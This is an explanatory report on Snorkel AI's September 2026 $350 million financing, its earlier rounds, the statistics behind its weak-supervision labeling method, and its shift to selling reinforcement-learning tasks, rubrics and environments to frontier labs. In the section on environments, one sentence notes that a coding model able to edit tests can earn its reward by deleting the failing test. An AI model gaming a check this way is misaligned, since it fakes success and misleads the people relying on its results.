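# Snorkel AI's $350 million financing of September 2026

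## What did Snorkel AI announce in September 2026?

Snorkel AI is a San Francisco company that makes training data for artificial intelligence. On September 22, 2026, it announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Two venture capital firms, Insight Partners and S32, led the round. Addition, a venture firm that already owned part of the company, also invested. Evertiq's *Snorkel raises $350 million to scale data factory for frontier AI* (2026), a trade-news account of the press release, describes Addition's participation as "significant" but gives no dollar figure.

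Snorkel sells finished sets of training examples, tasks for AI models to practice on, instructions for scoring their attempts, and simulated workplaces where the attempts take place. Its customers include frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), large cloud computing companies, other businesses and the US federal government. The customer list comes from 張 (2026), *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*, a Chinese-language report that draws on a Reuters interview with the chief executive, Alex Ratner. 張 adds that computer programming data is among the most sought-after, but does not name any of the labs.

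OpenAI publicly lists Snorkel as a partner, but the entry, OpenAI's *Snorkel AI*, is mainly about Snorkel helping businesses and government agencies build specialized agents on OpenAI's models, in fields such as financial services and health care. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running a program or filling in a form, as well as answering questions.) The entry also mentions work with "leading AI labs" but doesn't name them, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI itself buys Snorkel's training data.

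Ratner founded the company in 2019 with Chris Ré, Paroma Varma, Braden Hancock and Henry Ehrenberg. According to Greylock, a venture firm and early backer, the team had already spent five years on the Snorkel Project, a research effort at the Stanford AI Lab. The company first sold software for making training data, then switched in 2025 to selling the data itself.

Six new investors joined the two lead firms: March Capital, Blumberg Capital, Allegis Capital, Frontline, Standard and Third Point Ventures. Addition and seven other earlier investors put in more money. The seven were Greylock, Lightspeed, GV, Factory, Prosperity7, Walden Catalyst and Wells Fargo. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that GV is the startup fund of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet, which runs a frontier lab, therefore has a stake in a company that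 supplies such labs.

### How AI developers use this kind of data

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training is the training that follows, which makes the model useful and skilled at particular tasks. For example, post-training can teach a model that already knows how to continue a page of computer code to find and fix a bug when a user asks. Snorkel's products are used in post-training and in testing the resulting models.

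Supervised learning trains a model on examples that come with the correct answer. A bank might collect ten thousand contracts, have lawyers mark which ones contain a penalty clause, and use them to train a model to spot such clauses in new contracts. Snorkel's first product, the software platform Snorkel Flow, reduced the labor this marking required.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A coding model might try fifty repairs to the same broken program and learn from the three that work. Deutscher describes the datasets for this method as questions without answers. This is accurate for what the model sees, but the person who wrote the task often keeps a correct answer or a set of tests for scoring.

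A model makes these attempts in an environment, a simulated setting where it works on a task and receives a score. Deutscher's example is a simulated version of a software developer's workstation. Snorkel AI explains on its research page, *We develop methods, benchmarks, and training systems*, that the environment determines what an agent can observe, what it can change, which actions it can take and which behavior earns a reward. If a coding environment lets the model edit the tests as well as the program, the model can earn its reward by deleting the test that fails.

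Developers can score some tasks with a verifier, a program or model that automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded, for instance by running the repaired code and comparing its output with the expected output. For tasks without such a simple check, they use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a person or another model grades an answer. A rubric for medical advice might give five points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, give two for asking about current medicines, and subtract four for suggesting a drug the patient is allergic to. Real rubrics are longer, and Deutscher reports that the criteria can fill several pages and that for a programming task they must cover all the security and performance requirements.

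Coverage of the round also uses two financial terms, valuation and annualized revenue run rate. A valuation is the value of a whole company implied by the price investors pay for part of it. If a firm pays $20 million in new money for a fifth of a startup, it values the startup at $100 million. This is a "post-money" valuation because it includes the $20 million just invested. Snorkel's $3.5 billion valuation is also post-money, according to *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. An annualized revenue run rate is the revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. A company that billed $10 million last month has a run rate of $120 million, even if it billed almost nothing the month before.

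### The earlier rounds

Startups usually raise money in stages, starting with a "seed" round and followed by rounds labeled by letter. Greylock and GV led Snorkel's seed round in spring 2019, and Greylock led the Series A that autumn. The company kept quiet about its work until July 2020 and had raised $15 million by then, according to an August 2020 article from Stanford.

The next round with a published valuation was the $85 million Series C of August 2021. Vanian (2021), in *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion*, reported that Addition and the asset manager BlackRock led it, and that it brought the total raised since 2019 to $135 million. Since Snorkel had raised $15 million by mid-2020, about $35 million must have come in between then and the Series C. Addition was a new investor, as DEVOPSdigest's *Snorkel AI Raises $85 Million in Series C Funding* (2021) noted, while BlackRock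 already held a stake. Addition also led the May 2025 round alone, so its large share in 2026 was its third big commitment to the company in a little over five years.

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Total raised to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C | August 2021 | $85 million | $1 billion | Addition, BlackRock | $135 million |
| Series D | May 2025 | $100 million | $1.3 billion | Addition | $237 million |
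| Series E | September 2026 | $350 million | $3.5 billion | Insight Partners, S32 | about $587 million |

The last total adds the new $350 million to the $237 million that Snorkel AI reported in 2025 in *Snorkel Evaluate and Snorkel Expert Data-as-a-Service empower enterprises*. It would be too low if Snorkel raised other money in the sixteen months between the two rounds. The company seems to have raised small amounts between rounds before, since the 2021 total and the 2025 round add up to $235 million, $2 million less than it reported. Either way, the 2026 round raised more than all the earlier ones combined.

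The 2026 list omits some earlier backers, including BlackRock and two investors from the 2025 round, the bank BNY and QBE Ventures. They may well still hold their shares, because the list names only those who bought in this round. Crowdfund Insider's *Snorkel AI Raises $100M in Series D to Accelerate Enterprise AI Development* names BNY as both an investor and, like the US Air Force, a user of Snorkel's products.

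### What Snorkel plans to do with the money

According to Evertiq's report on the press release, Snorkel's first aim is to expand the production capacity of what it calls its "agentic data factory", the human experts and AI models that together produce its datasets and environments. The experts design the scenarios and scoring standards, and AI models do much of the quality checking, according to 中财网.

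In 2021 Snorkel planned to use the money it raised to hire more staff and develop its technology further, and in 2025 it spoke of engineering, research and sales for its "AI Data Development Platform". It did not present either round as mainly a way to add capacity. The emphasis changed because Snorkel moved from selling software to selling finished data. Another copy of a software product costs little to supply, but each new order for data has to be produced, which takes experts, reviewers and computing.

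The second purpose in the release is "vertical and enterprise AI", meaning systems for particular industries and large organizations. 中财网 also mentions government work in connection with this purpose. Lonne Jaffe, a managing director at Insight Partners, said he expects Snorkel to take on longer and more complex work in health care, law and software engineering.

Snorkel also plans to extend its research and technology into new subject areas and new "modalities", meaning kinds of data such as text, images or sound. Evertiq's account does not specify which ones.

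The release mentions open research too, including a program of grants for public benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models.

The plans for hiring and AI safety come from press coverage. Deutscher, citing Reuters, reports that Snorkel will hire more engineers, invest in AI safety initiatives and support open-source benchmarks, and 中财网 reports that it will also recruit researchers. The safety plan is the vaguest, as Deutscher describes no project and gives no budget. Evertiq does not list safety among the uses of the money. The plan could mean a research team, or it could mean selling labs the data they need for safety testing, which would be ordinary business for Snorkel. None of these accounts breaks down the $350 million by purpose.

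### Who stated what

The terms of the deal are the most reliable part of this account. The press release, *Snorkel AI Raises $350M to Scale the Data Factory for Frontier AI* (Snorkel AI, 2026), names sixteen investors who would have reason to object if the amount or the price were wrong. Jaffe and Andy Harrison, the chief executive of S32, are quoted in it praising the company's growth and methods, but their praise deserves less weight because both had just bought shares.

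The release gave no figures for revenue or for how heavily Snorkel depends on its largest customers, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Snorkel AI Raised $350 Million at a $3.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), a short note for investors. Ratner wrote in a blog post the same day that the annualized revenue run rate had passed $375 million that week. He also called the round a "Series E" in that post.

Most of the other details come from Ratner's interview with Reuters, which other outlets summarized. According to 張's account of the interview, Snorkel works with tens of thousands of experts in fields such as programming, law and medicine. Both 張 and 中财网 report that the company expects to make a profit in 2026. Ratner was in a good position to judge this with only about three months of the year left, but it is still a forecast, and 張 says it depends on whether automation can hold down production costs.

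Most of what the coverage said about customers, experts and profits came from what one man had told one news agency, although several outlets in two languages carried the story within a day or so.

### Since the round

On October 7, 2026, in the main follow-up to the financing, Snorkel raised its commitment to the benchmark grants from $3 million to $30 million. The increase is consistent with the stated uses of the new money, which included open research. However, the commitment may not be $30 million in cash. In July, Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions* for the program offered data services, engineering and research help, but no cash funding.

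Otherwise, the company kept publishing research and test results. In mid-October, it posted talks from the Frontier Data Summit. On November 12, *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on 26 difficult coding tasks, three days after Anthropic released the newer one.

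## How did Snorkel's original labeling method work?

Snorkel began with requests from researchers who had plenty of data but no time to label it. Alex Ratner joined the Stanford AI Lab as a doctoral student in 2014, expecting to work on algorithms. According to Greylock's *How Snorkel’s Obsession with Data Fuels Its Success in Enterprise AI*, researchers elsewhere at Stanford kept asking the lab for help with labeling instead. Genomics teams had to mark up thousands of patient records before they could train a model on them, and radiologists had the same problem with medical images. Ratner says the lab ignored these requests at first because most AI researchers considered labeling someone else's chore. In the summer of 2015 his adviser, Christopher Ré, suggested that he look into the requests as an "afternoon project".

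Ré's group had already built DeepDive, a system that took logical rules from its users. It became a company called Lattice Data, which Apple bought, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020). Snorkel also used rules from experts. When a radiologist marks an X-ray "abnormal", she gives a model one label without her reason for it. If she can state the reason as a rule of thumb, a computer can apply it to a hundred thousand cases. But rules of thumb are often wrong, and they contradict each other. Training on labels from such imperfect sources is called weak supervision, and most of Snorkel's method deals with handling the errors.

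### From rules to a trained model

An expert who can program, or who works with a programmer, starts by writing labeling functions, which are short programs that each vote for an example's label or abstain. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives one for deciding whether a sentence in a medical paper states that a chemical causes a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two names, the function votes "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease comes first. Otherwise it abstains. Another function might look the pair up in a database of known drug effects, and a third might use an older model's guess.

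The computer then runs every function on every unlabeled example. This produces a table with a row for each example and a column for each function, and many of its cells are blank. In five tasks from the 2017 paper, the average example received only 1.2 to 2.3 votes.

Next, a statistical model called the label model estimates how reliable each function is and turns the votes on each example into a probability, such as "28% likely to be true". The last step is to train an ordinary machine learning model on the examples, using these probabilities as labels. For the 28% example, training gives "true" a weight of 0.28 and "false" a weight of 0.72, so uncertain labels push the model less strongly toward either answer.

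Snorkel trains a final model on the label model's labels because the labeling functions only catch patterns that somebody thought of. In the medical data, all 33 labeling functions abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". The final model, a neural network, still recognized it as a causal claim because it had learned from other examples how such claims tend to be worded. The final model can also use a different kind of data from the functions. In a radiology task, the functions used doctors' written reports while the network learned from the matching X-rays, so it could classify a new X-ray that came with no report.

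Users still label some examples by hand. They need one set to look at while writing functions and another to test the final model, though both can be far smaller than a normal training set.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

The label model estimates how accurate each function is from how often the functions agree with one another, without using any correct answers. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Ré's lab, gives a version simple enough to do by hand.

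Suppose three functions each vote +1 (yes) or -1 (no) on every example. Each function has a value *a*, equal to twice its accuracy minus one, so *a* is 1 for a function that is always right and 0 for one that guesses at random. Multiplying two functions' votes on the same example gives +1 if they agree and -1 if they disagree, so the average product over the dataset can be computed from the votes alone.

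Call the two votes v1 and v2 and the unknown correct label y. The product v1 × y is +1 when the first function is right and -1 when it is wrong, so its average is a1. Because y × y is always 1, v1 × v2 equals (v1 × y) × (v2 × y). If the two functions make their errors independently, and each is as accurate on the true yeses as on the true noes, the average of that product is the product of the averages:

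average of v1 × v2 = a1 × a2

One pair of functions gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to solve for them. Three functions form three pairs, which give three equations, enough to solve for three unknowns. For example, functions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 have *a* values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Pair of functions | Agree | Disagree | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
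| 1 and 2 | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 42% | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 54% | 46% | 0.08 |

Someone who knew only the last column could recover the rest. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.08 cancels a2 and a3 and leaves a1 squared, which is 0.64. So a1 is 0.8, and the first function is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.32 and 0.16 by 0.8 then gives 0.4 for a2 and 0.2 for a3. The same averages fit three functions all worse than guessing, with values of -0.8, -0.4 and -0.2. The method rules this out by assuming that the functions are better than chance on average.

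The accuracies matter when the functions disagree. Suppose the best function votes no and the other two vote yes, so a majority vote would give yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the chance of seeing these votes when the answer is yes is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.042. When the answer is no, it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.108. The probability of yes is therefore 0.042 divided by 0.150, or 28%, so the function that is right 90% of the time outweighs the two less accurate ones.

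The calculation needs many examples. With 1,000, chance would typically move the 0.08 in the table up or down by about 0.03. At 0.05, the first function's calculated accuracy would be slightly above 100%. With 100,000 examples, the typical error shrinks to 0.003, and the estimated accuracy is within about a percentage point of the true value. The method suited the people who came to Ratner because they had plenty of unlabeled data.

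The early Snorkel papers used a slower calculation, which gradually adjusts the estimated accuracies until they make the observed votes as probable as possible. Fu and colleagues found that their shortcut was 170 times faster on average on tasks with a simple structure. Dawid and Skene had already published a statistical method for the same underlying problem in 1979, estimating the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the right answers.

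### When functions share their mistakes

The method depends on the functions making their errors independently, but people often write functions that don't. Suppose the third function in the example is a copy of the second, perhaps because both search for the same phrase in slightly different ways. Those two agree every time, so their average product is 1, and each has an average product of 0.32 with the first function. The same arithmetic then gives the two copies an estimated accuracy of 100% and lowers the estimate for the best function from 90% to 66%.

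In a worse case from the 2017 paper, five functions always vote together and are right half the time, while five independent ones are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates their accuracy from how much they agree, so it rates the first five as perfect and the other five as no better than chance.

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) let users declare which functions were related, for instance that two were similar or that one corrected another. This was hard to do well because users kept changing their functions. The 2017 system instead looked for correlated pairs in the functions' votes, which took about 15 seconds for 100 functions and 10,000 examples. Modeling every possible pair took about 45 minutes.

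### What the early papers found

In the 2016 paper, Ratner and colleagues tested the method on three tasks that required extracting facts from text: relations between people and organizations in the news, links between genetic mutations and physical traits, and interactions between genes. They or their collaborators had already built a system for each task, with 40, 146 and 7 rules respectively. These systems put their rules in a fixed order and took the label from the first one that applied. The researchers kept the rules and replaced the fixed order with a label model. The average gain was 2.34 points of F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

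That is a modest gain, but developers had often spent weeks or more tuning the older systems. Both the old and new systems used rules, so the comparison doesn't measure the method against hand labeling. In a small test of that in the same paper, a handful of bioinformatics researchers spent under eight hours writing functions to find disease names, and the resulting model came within 10 F1 points of one trained on hand labels.

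The paper also proved that, under strong assumptions and for a fixed number of functions, error falls with the number of unlabeled examples at the same rate as it normally does with labeled ones. One assumption is that the votes contain everything the data can reveal about the correct label.

The 2017 paper presented Snorkel as a complete system and compared it with hand labeling on four tasks. Snorkel matched hand labeling at 54.2 F1 on finding married couples in news articles, using 11 functions. On the chemical and disease task, it scored 45.3, against 47.3 for hand labeling. It trailed by about four points on the X-rays and three on judging the mood of tweets about the weather, with a different measure for each task. Training on the label model's probabilities also beat training on a plain average of the votes in all six of the paper's tasks, by 0.5 to 5.5 points.

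For its user study, the team invited 15 researchers to a two-day workshop, and 14 of them wrote functions for the married couples task. Their day of teaching included two and a half hours to write the functions. The team compared the resulting models with ones trained on seven hours of hand labeling by online crowd workers, about 2,500 labels at ten seconds each. The Snorkel users' models averaged 30.4 F1, and the hand-labeled models averaged 20.9. Eight users matched or beat hand labeling, but scores varied widely among the 14, from 12.0 to 48.7.

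The task favored rules in one respect. Only about 8% of the pairs of names were married couples, so seven hours of labeling by hand would have found roughly 200 of them. A rule that searches for "wife" or "husband" can find many more in a large collection of articles.

Google then tried the approach on a larger scale. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a developer there who quickly wrote ten functions to label 684,000 items by topic. The resulting classifier did as well as one trained on 80,000 hand labels. In another case, Google widened a product category to include accessories and parts, so every item previously labeled "not in the category" needed a new label. One developer wrote eight functions instead and matched the results of 12,000 hand labels. This is probably the best argument for the method, because when a category changes, editing rules is easier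 than relabeling items by hand.

Critics later doubted how much work the method saves. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues found that on many standard tests, a model trained on 50 correct labels matched or beat some weakly supervised models. In *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), Zhang, Cai and colleagues got similar results on the old tests but attributed them to the tests' design, since they mostly had a few categories of about equal size. When the task was sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, a model trained only on hand labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match one that also had weak labels.

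In their results, however, a simple majority vote usually did about as well as Snorkel's label model or slightly better. On a set of unfair clauses in online terms of service, a model trained on the 200 available hand labels alone scored 0.35 out of 1. Adding weak labels raised this to 0.56 with Snorkel's label model and 0.58 with a majority vote. Most of the benefit came from having good rules, and little from weighting them. The 2017 paper had partly predicted this, explaining that weighting helps most when examples get a moderate number of votes. With few votes there are few disagreements to settle, and with a great many the majority is usually right anyway.

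### Snorkel Flow and a cancer hospital

Snorkel Flow turned the research code into software for large organizations. One of the first big customers was a US bank that had to find every use of LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark being phased out, in its contracts around the world. Users wrote labeling functions in code or through menus, and the software then trained a model and flagged the model's likely errors, according to Alex Liu's 2023 profile of Snorkel AI for Contrary Research. Flow was designed for text that was private, changed often or needed an expert to read, such as contracts and medical notes. One customer told Liu that Flow was strong on text but still at the prototype stage for images.

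Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, used Flow to find patients who might suit clinical trials. Its data scientists wanted to sort patient records into five classes based on what was written in them about HER-2, a protein that matters in many cancers. According to Snorkel AI's *Scaling clinical trial screening with document classification*, they had 3,200 records that the hospital had already labeled. They loaded 2,300 of these into Flow as training data, kept 500 of the labels for analysis, and hid the rest. An engineer wrote eight labeling functions, and the team trained a fairly simple model on the functions' combined votes.

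The first model classified some HER-2 positive records as negative because the word "negative" appeared often in them, presumably about other tests. The engineer wrote a function that counted the word only when it appeared near "HER-2", and retraining fixed the error. The team also found that many of the experts' labels were wrong. The final model classified 92% of the test records correctly.

The engineer said this took a few hours, while his earlier attempt with hand-written text patterns had meant reading hundreds or thousands of pathology reports. That is a real saving, but Snorkel wrote the account to sell its software and left out the most useful comparison, a score for the same model trained directly on the hospital's own labels, which covered all 2,300 training records. In a newer version on its website, Snorkel gives the same account and figures but credits "Snorkel's experts" with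 helping to write the functions and no longer names Flow as the tool.

### What large language models changed

The method at first used language models as one more source of votes. *Language Models in the Loop*, a 2022 paper by Smith, Fries and colleagues, all affiliated with Snorkel AI, used prompts as labeling functions. For example, a user looking for spam could ask a model whether a comment tells the reader to click on a link, and count a "yes" as a vote for spam. The label model then estimated how reliable each question was, as it would for any other rule.

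As the models improved, users could skip writing rules and ask a model for the label directly. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labeling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders. They could not distinguish the models' pattern of labels from the humans', and traced the disagreements on both sides to ambiguous texts and instructions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes researchers' attention moving from simple labeling, which models increasingly handle, to expert-level work and the best use of scarce expert time. Memorial Sloan Kettering has since announced that it is bringing in a generative AI system from another company, Triomics, to match patients with trials. In the announcement, *MSK to Deploy Triomics’ AI Platform to Improve Clinical Trial Matching*, the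 hospital discloses a financial interest in Triomics and does not mention the earlier HER-2 model.

Labeling functions still have some uses, partly because they are cheap to run. Labeling several million items with a top model costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). Huang, Cao and colleagues, in *The ALCHEmist*, cut such costs by a factor of about 500 by asking a language model to write labeling programs instead of labels. In October 2026, *SALUS* used labeling functions and a label model to find wrong answers in benchmarks that test how well AI turns plain questions into database queries.

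Researchers have also used these statistics to judge AI's answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, including Ré, had a language model write many answers to each question and used other models to judge them. The judges varied widely in accuracy. The researchers estimated each judge's reliability mostly from its agreement with the others, much as Snorkel did with labeling functions, and used the weighted votes to pick an answer. This worked much better than a plain average of the judges' scores, but the team needed correct answers for about 1% of the questions and had to remove the worst judges first.

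However, weak supervision could not supply the difficult new tasks that AI developers increasingly wanted. A labeling function takes an existing example and picks a label from a predefined list. To teach a model to repair hard bugs, someone has to supply the broken program, the environment and the tests, although votes from labeling functions can help score the model's attempts.

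## Why did Snorkel move from selling software to selling finished data?

By 2025 the frontier labs were spending heavily on hard new tasks, which Snorkel's labeling software couldn't produce. Snorkel began selling finished data in May 2025, then cut about an eighth of its staff that September as it moved away from its older business.

### The change in 2025

Snorkel launched two products alongside its $100 million round at the end of May 2025. Snorkel Evaluate was software companies could use to test their own AI systems. Expert Data-as-a-Service let customers order datasets that Snorkel made with the help of specialists, instead of buying software and making the data themselves.

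At first the service looked like an addition to the old business. In a short item about a Forbes article on the round, Snorkel AI (2025) described itself as moving from data labeling to AI evaluation for enterprises that wanted to check and tune their models. The item doesn't mention selling to frontier labs. AIM Research's *Snorkel AI Bet on Expert Data, But Can They Keep Up?*, published soon after the launch, doubted the company's prospects because rivals such as Labelbox and Scale AI already offered to handle the whole job.

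By September 2025, the data service was replacing the software business. Business Insider's *AI training unicorn Snorkel AI just laid off 13% of its workforce* (2025) reported that Snorkel had dismissed 31 of its 240 employees, mainly because of the shift to data-as-a-service. Software engineering lost the most people, while most AI and research staff kept their jobs. The global head of business development and the director of AI solutions engineering were also laid off. The cuts roughly fit a company that planned to build and install less software but still needed researchers to design datasets.

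Annualized revenue was about $20 million at around that time, according to 張, and a year later Ratner put it above $375 million.

Ratner now gives the service a later starting date. In his September 2026 blog post, which Deutscher quotes, he wrote that Snorkel had launched its "new data-as-a-service offering nearly a year ago", and 張 gives the month as September 2025. But Crowdfund Insider reported in May 2025 that any customer could already buy both new products. Perhaps Snorkel redesigned the service for frontier labs in September and counts that as the launch. The date matters a little because Ratner also wrote that the company had grown more than eighteenfold since the launch. Counting from September leaves out the first four months, when the service was on sale and total revenue was still small.

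### What the labs wanted to buy

For about a year and a half, OpenAI improved its main models without replacing their base model, which is the model before post-training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a market study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o. The gains came from post-training, especially from using more computing power for reinforcement learning. Other labs were still getting a lot from larger base models, but OpenAI's results showed how much post-training could improve a model.

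Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks. A base model can learn from almost any web page, because the text supplies the next word to predict. But before a page of legal advice can serve as a reinforcement learning task, someone has to turn it into a problem, decide which documents the model may see, and write a way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Kourabi and Patel write that developers have to build most such tasks from scratch.

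Programming is a partial exception. Public code archives record how people fixed bugs, often with tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. The SWE-rebench project automatically filtered about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public projects for this kind of evidence and got 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5% of the total. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the public site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

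Labs can collect some coding tasks from the web, but their competitors can collect the same ones. Private code is more valuable. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed startups just to turn their code into environments.

Law and medicine have no comparable public archive. Contracts and medical papers are easy to find online, but they don't come with tests that a computer can run. A specialist has to specify what a competent answer should contain, and this takes longer as the tasks get longer. Snorkel worked with Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms, to test AI agents on legal research tasks that take lawyers 10 to 15 hours, according to the notes to an episode of the podcast Chain of Thought. In that episode, Ratner discussed expertise in fields such as law, finance and coding as the new bottleneck in AI development.

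OpenAI's GDPval test gives an idea of the work that labs now want their models to do. It has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as filing a tax return for a fictional person or preparing slides for a client of a holiday resort. Many would take a person several hours. OpenAI wrote them with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. Training a model to do such work requires far more tasks like these than testing it does.

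Labs don't use everything they buy for reinforcement learning. They can also run a strong model in an environment and use its best attempts as examples for supervised learning. Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed people in the business and found that companies building environments don't always know how their customers use them. A supplier of both environments and worked examples therefore has some protection if a lab changes its training method. Ratner made a related argument on the podcast when he criticized vendors that sell only environments.

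Snorkel entered a crowded market when it made this change. Epoch AI's account of who builds environments discusses the established data suppliers Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. AllMind AI, a news service, reports that Surge set up a separate internal organization for the work after a "significant increase" in demand. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Snorkel was larger than these startups and had years of research on data quality.

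### How much the labs spend

張 cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each frontier lab spends about $1 billion a year on human-made training data. 張 doesn't name the publication, so it is unclear when SemiAnalysis made the estimate or which costs it included.

Two earlier figures are similar but measure something else. AllMind AI reported that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, which was one lab's possible budget for one kind of product. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annualized revenue at close to $1 billion, which is one supplier's income from all its customers.

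A newer estimate from SemiAnalysis is higher. Its analysts recorded a discussion of the AI market on July 15, 2026, which 许 summarized in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The analysts expected the frontier labs to budget a combined total of well over $10 billion for reinforcement learning data and environments in 2026. That is an average of over $1 billion per lab, unless they were counting more than ten labs. The newer figure also seems to cover a narrower category than "human-made training data", which would make the difference even larger.

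Individual labs probably differ widely from the average. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic, although it buys from fewer suppliers. Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies and was often a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think it wanted many competing suppliers to push prices down. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams did much of the buying. All of this comes from outside estimates or reports, not from the labs' published accounts.

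Prices for single items help explain why the totals are so large. A simulated copy of a website, used to teach a model to click through an online shop, often cost about $20,000 according to Kourabi and Patel, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 500 would cost $10 million. Difficult programming tasks are a much bigger expense. 许 reports that labs will pay more than $10,000 for one of the best, which can take an engineer a whole day to design. At $10,000 each, a set as large as the one DeepSeek took from GitHub would cost about $247 million.

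Even a small share of this spending would greatly increase Snorkel's revenue. One percent of $10 billion is $100 million, five times the roughly $20 million in annualized revenue that Snorkel had before the change. Snorkel had to sell its software to banks, hospitals and insurers one at a time, and each had to learn to use it, whereas a lab that likes a first batch of tasks can order more.

### Meta's deal with Scale AI

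Snorkel also changed direction just as the labs were looking for new suppliers. Scale AI had been one of their largest data contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and hired its chief executive.

This was awkward for Scale's other customers because a lab's orders reveal a good deal about its plans. If a lab suddenly orders thousands of spreadsheet tasks, a competitor could guess that its current model is weak with spreadsheets and that it is working on the problem. Several labs mostly stopped using Scale after the deal. Kourabi and Patel say the labs did this to keep Meta from seeing the data they wanted most. AllMind AI names Google and OpenAI among the customers Scale lost.

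In July Scale laid off 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told staff in a memo that Scale had expanded its core labeling business too quickly (Zeff 2025, *Scale AI lays off 14% of staff, largely in data-labeling business*). The Meta deal may therefore explain only part of Scale's decline. Kourabi and Patel also note that work had already begun to move to other suppliers, such as Surge.

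The evidence that Snorkel gained from all this is circumstantial. Snorkel was already selling its data service before Meta made the deal, so the deal can't have been the reason for starting it, though it may have encouraged the company to commit to the service in September. Snorkel's sales also didn't jump immediately. Its annualized revenue was still only about $20 million some three months after the deal, when Scale had already made its cuts.

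Other companies were better placed to take over the work. Kourabi and Patel name Mercor, Handshake, Surge and Aboda.ai as firms that labs use to hire experts, and list nine more companies that build environments. Snorkel is on neither list, although the second ends with "many others". Snorkel may have won some of Scale's former customers later, when its own sales were growing fast, but this is hard to check because it doesn't name the labs it works for.

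Snorkel may have gained more clearly from investors' interest. According to 張, the Meta deal made data suppliers look like strategic infrastructure and led investors as well as customers to look for alternatives to Scale. Mercor and Surge also attracted new money. A company selling expert-made data to frontier labs was easier to finance in 2026 than it would have been before the Meta deal, which valued Scale at $29 billion.

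### The forecast that text will run out

張 gives another reason for the demand, Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that good public text could run out between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI compared the amount of usable text people have written with the growing amount developers use to train their largest models.

It is too early to judge the forecast, because the first year of its range is not quite over and a shortage in 2031 would fit it as well as one in 2026. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had made significant gains by scaling up the first stage of training. This suggests that a lack of text had not yet stopped progress at that stage, though it doesn't show how much text was left.

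A text shortage would also explain only part of Snorkel's growth. 張 connects the forecast to labs' licensing of private data, and a publisher's archive could replace some missing web text. But labs need things that no amount of web text would provide, such as an environment for practicing hospital paperwork or a rubric for a 12-hour legal research task. They need these because of how they now train models, and would need them even if Epoch AI's forecast turned out to be wrong.

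### What is left of the enterprise business

Snorkel still sells to businesses, but it has changed what it offers them. In November 2026, the menu on its website listed two main products: data development for frontier AI and "specialized agents", which the menu described as custom AI systems. Neither Snorkel Flow nor Snorkel Evaluate appeared beside them. A bank that once licensed software so its own staff could build a model can now pay Snorkel to build the system, much as a lab pays for finished data.

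Custom agents also give Snorkel a use for its experts and methods outside the labs. An insurer's claims agent, for example, needs realistic test cases and a rubric for judging its decisions, just as a frontier model does. But Snorkel would have to learn each new client's documents and rules, which makes it harder to sell the same work to another client.

Some of this work comes through partnerships. OpenAI lists Snorkel as a partner that builds agents on OpenAI's models, and Snorkel also has partnerships with Microsoft and the large consulting firm Accenture. These companies can introduce Snorkel to clients it would struggle to reach alone, but the partnerships are poor evidence of how well the agents work or how many clients have bought one.

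Memorial Sloan Kettering's document classifier produced a measured result with Snorkel Flow, Snorkel's older labeling software. The result supports that software but doesn't show how well Snorkel's custom agents perform.

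## How are expert-made training tasks and environments built?

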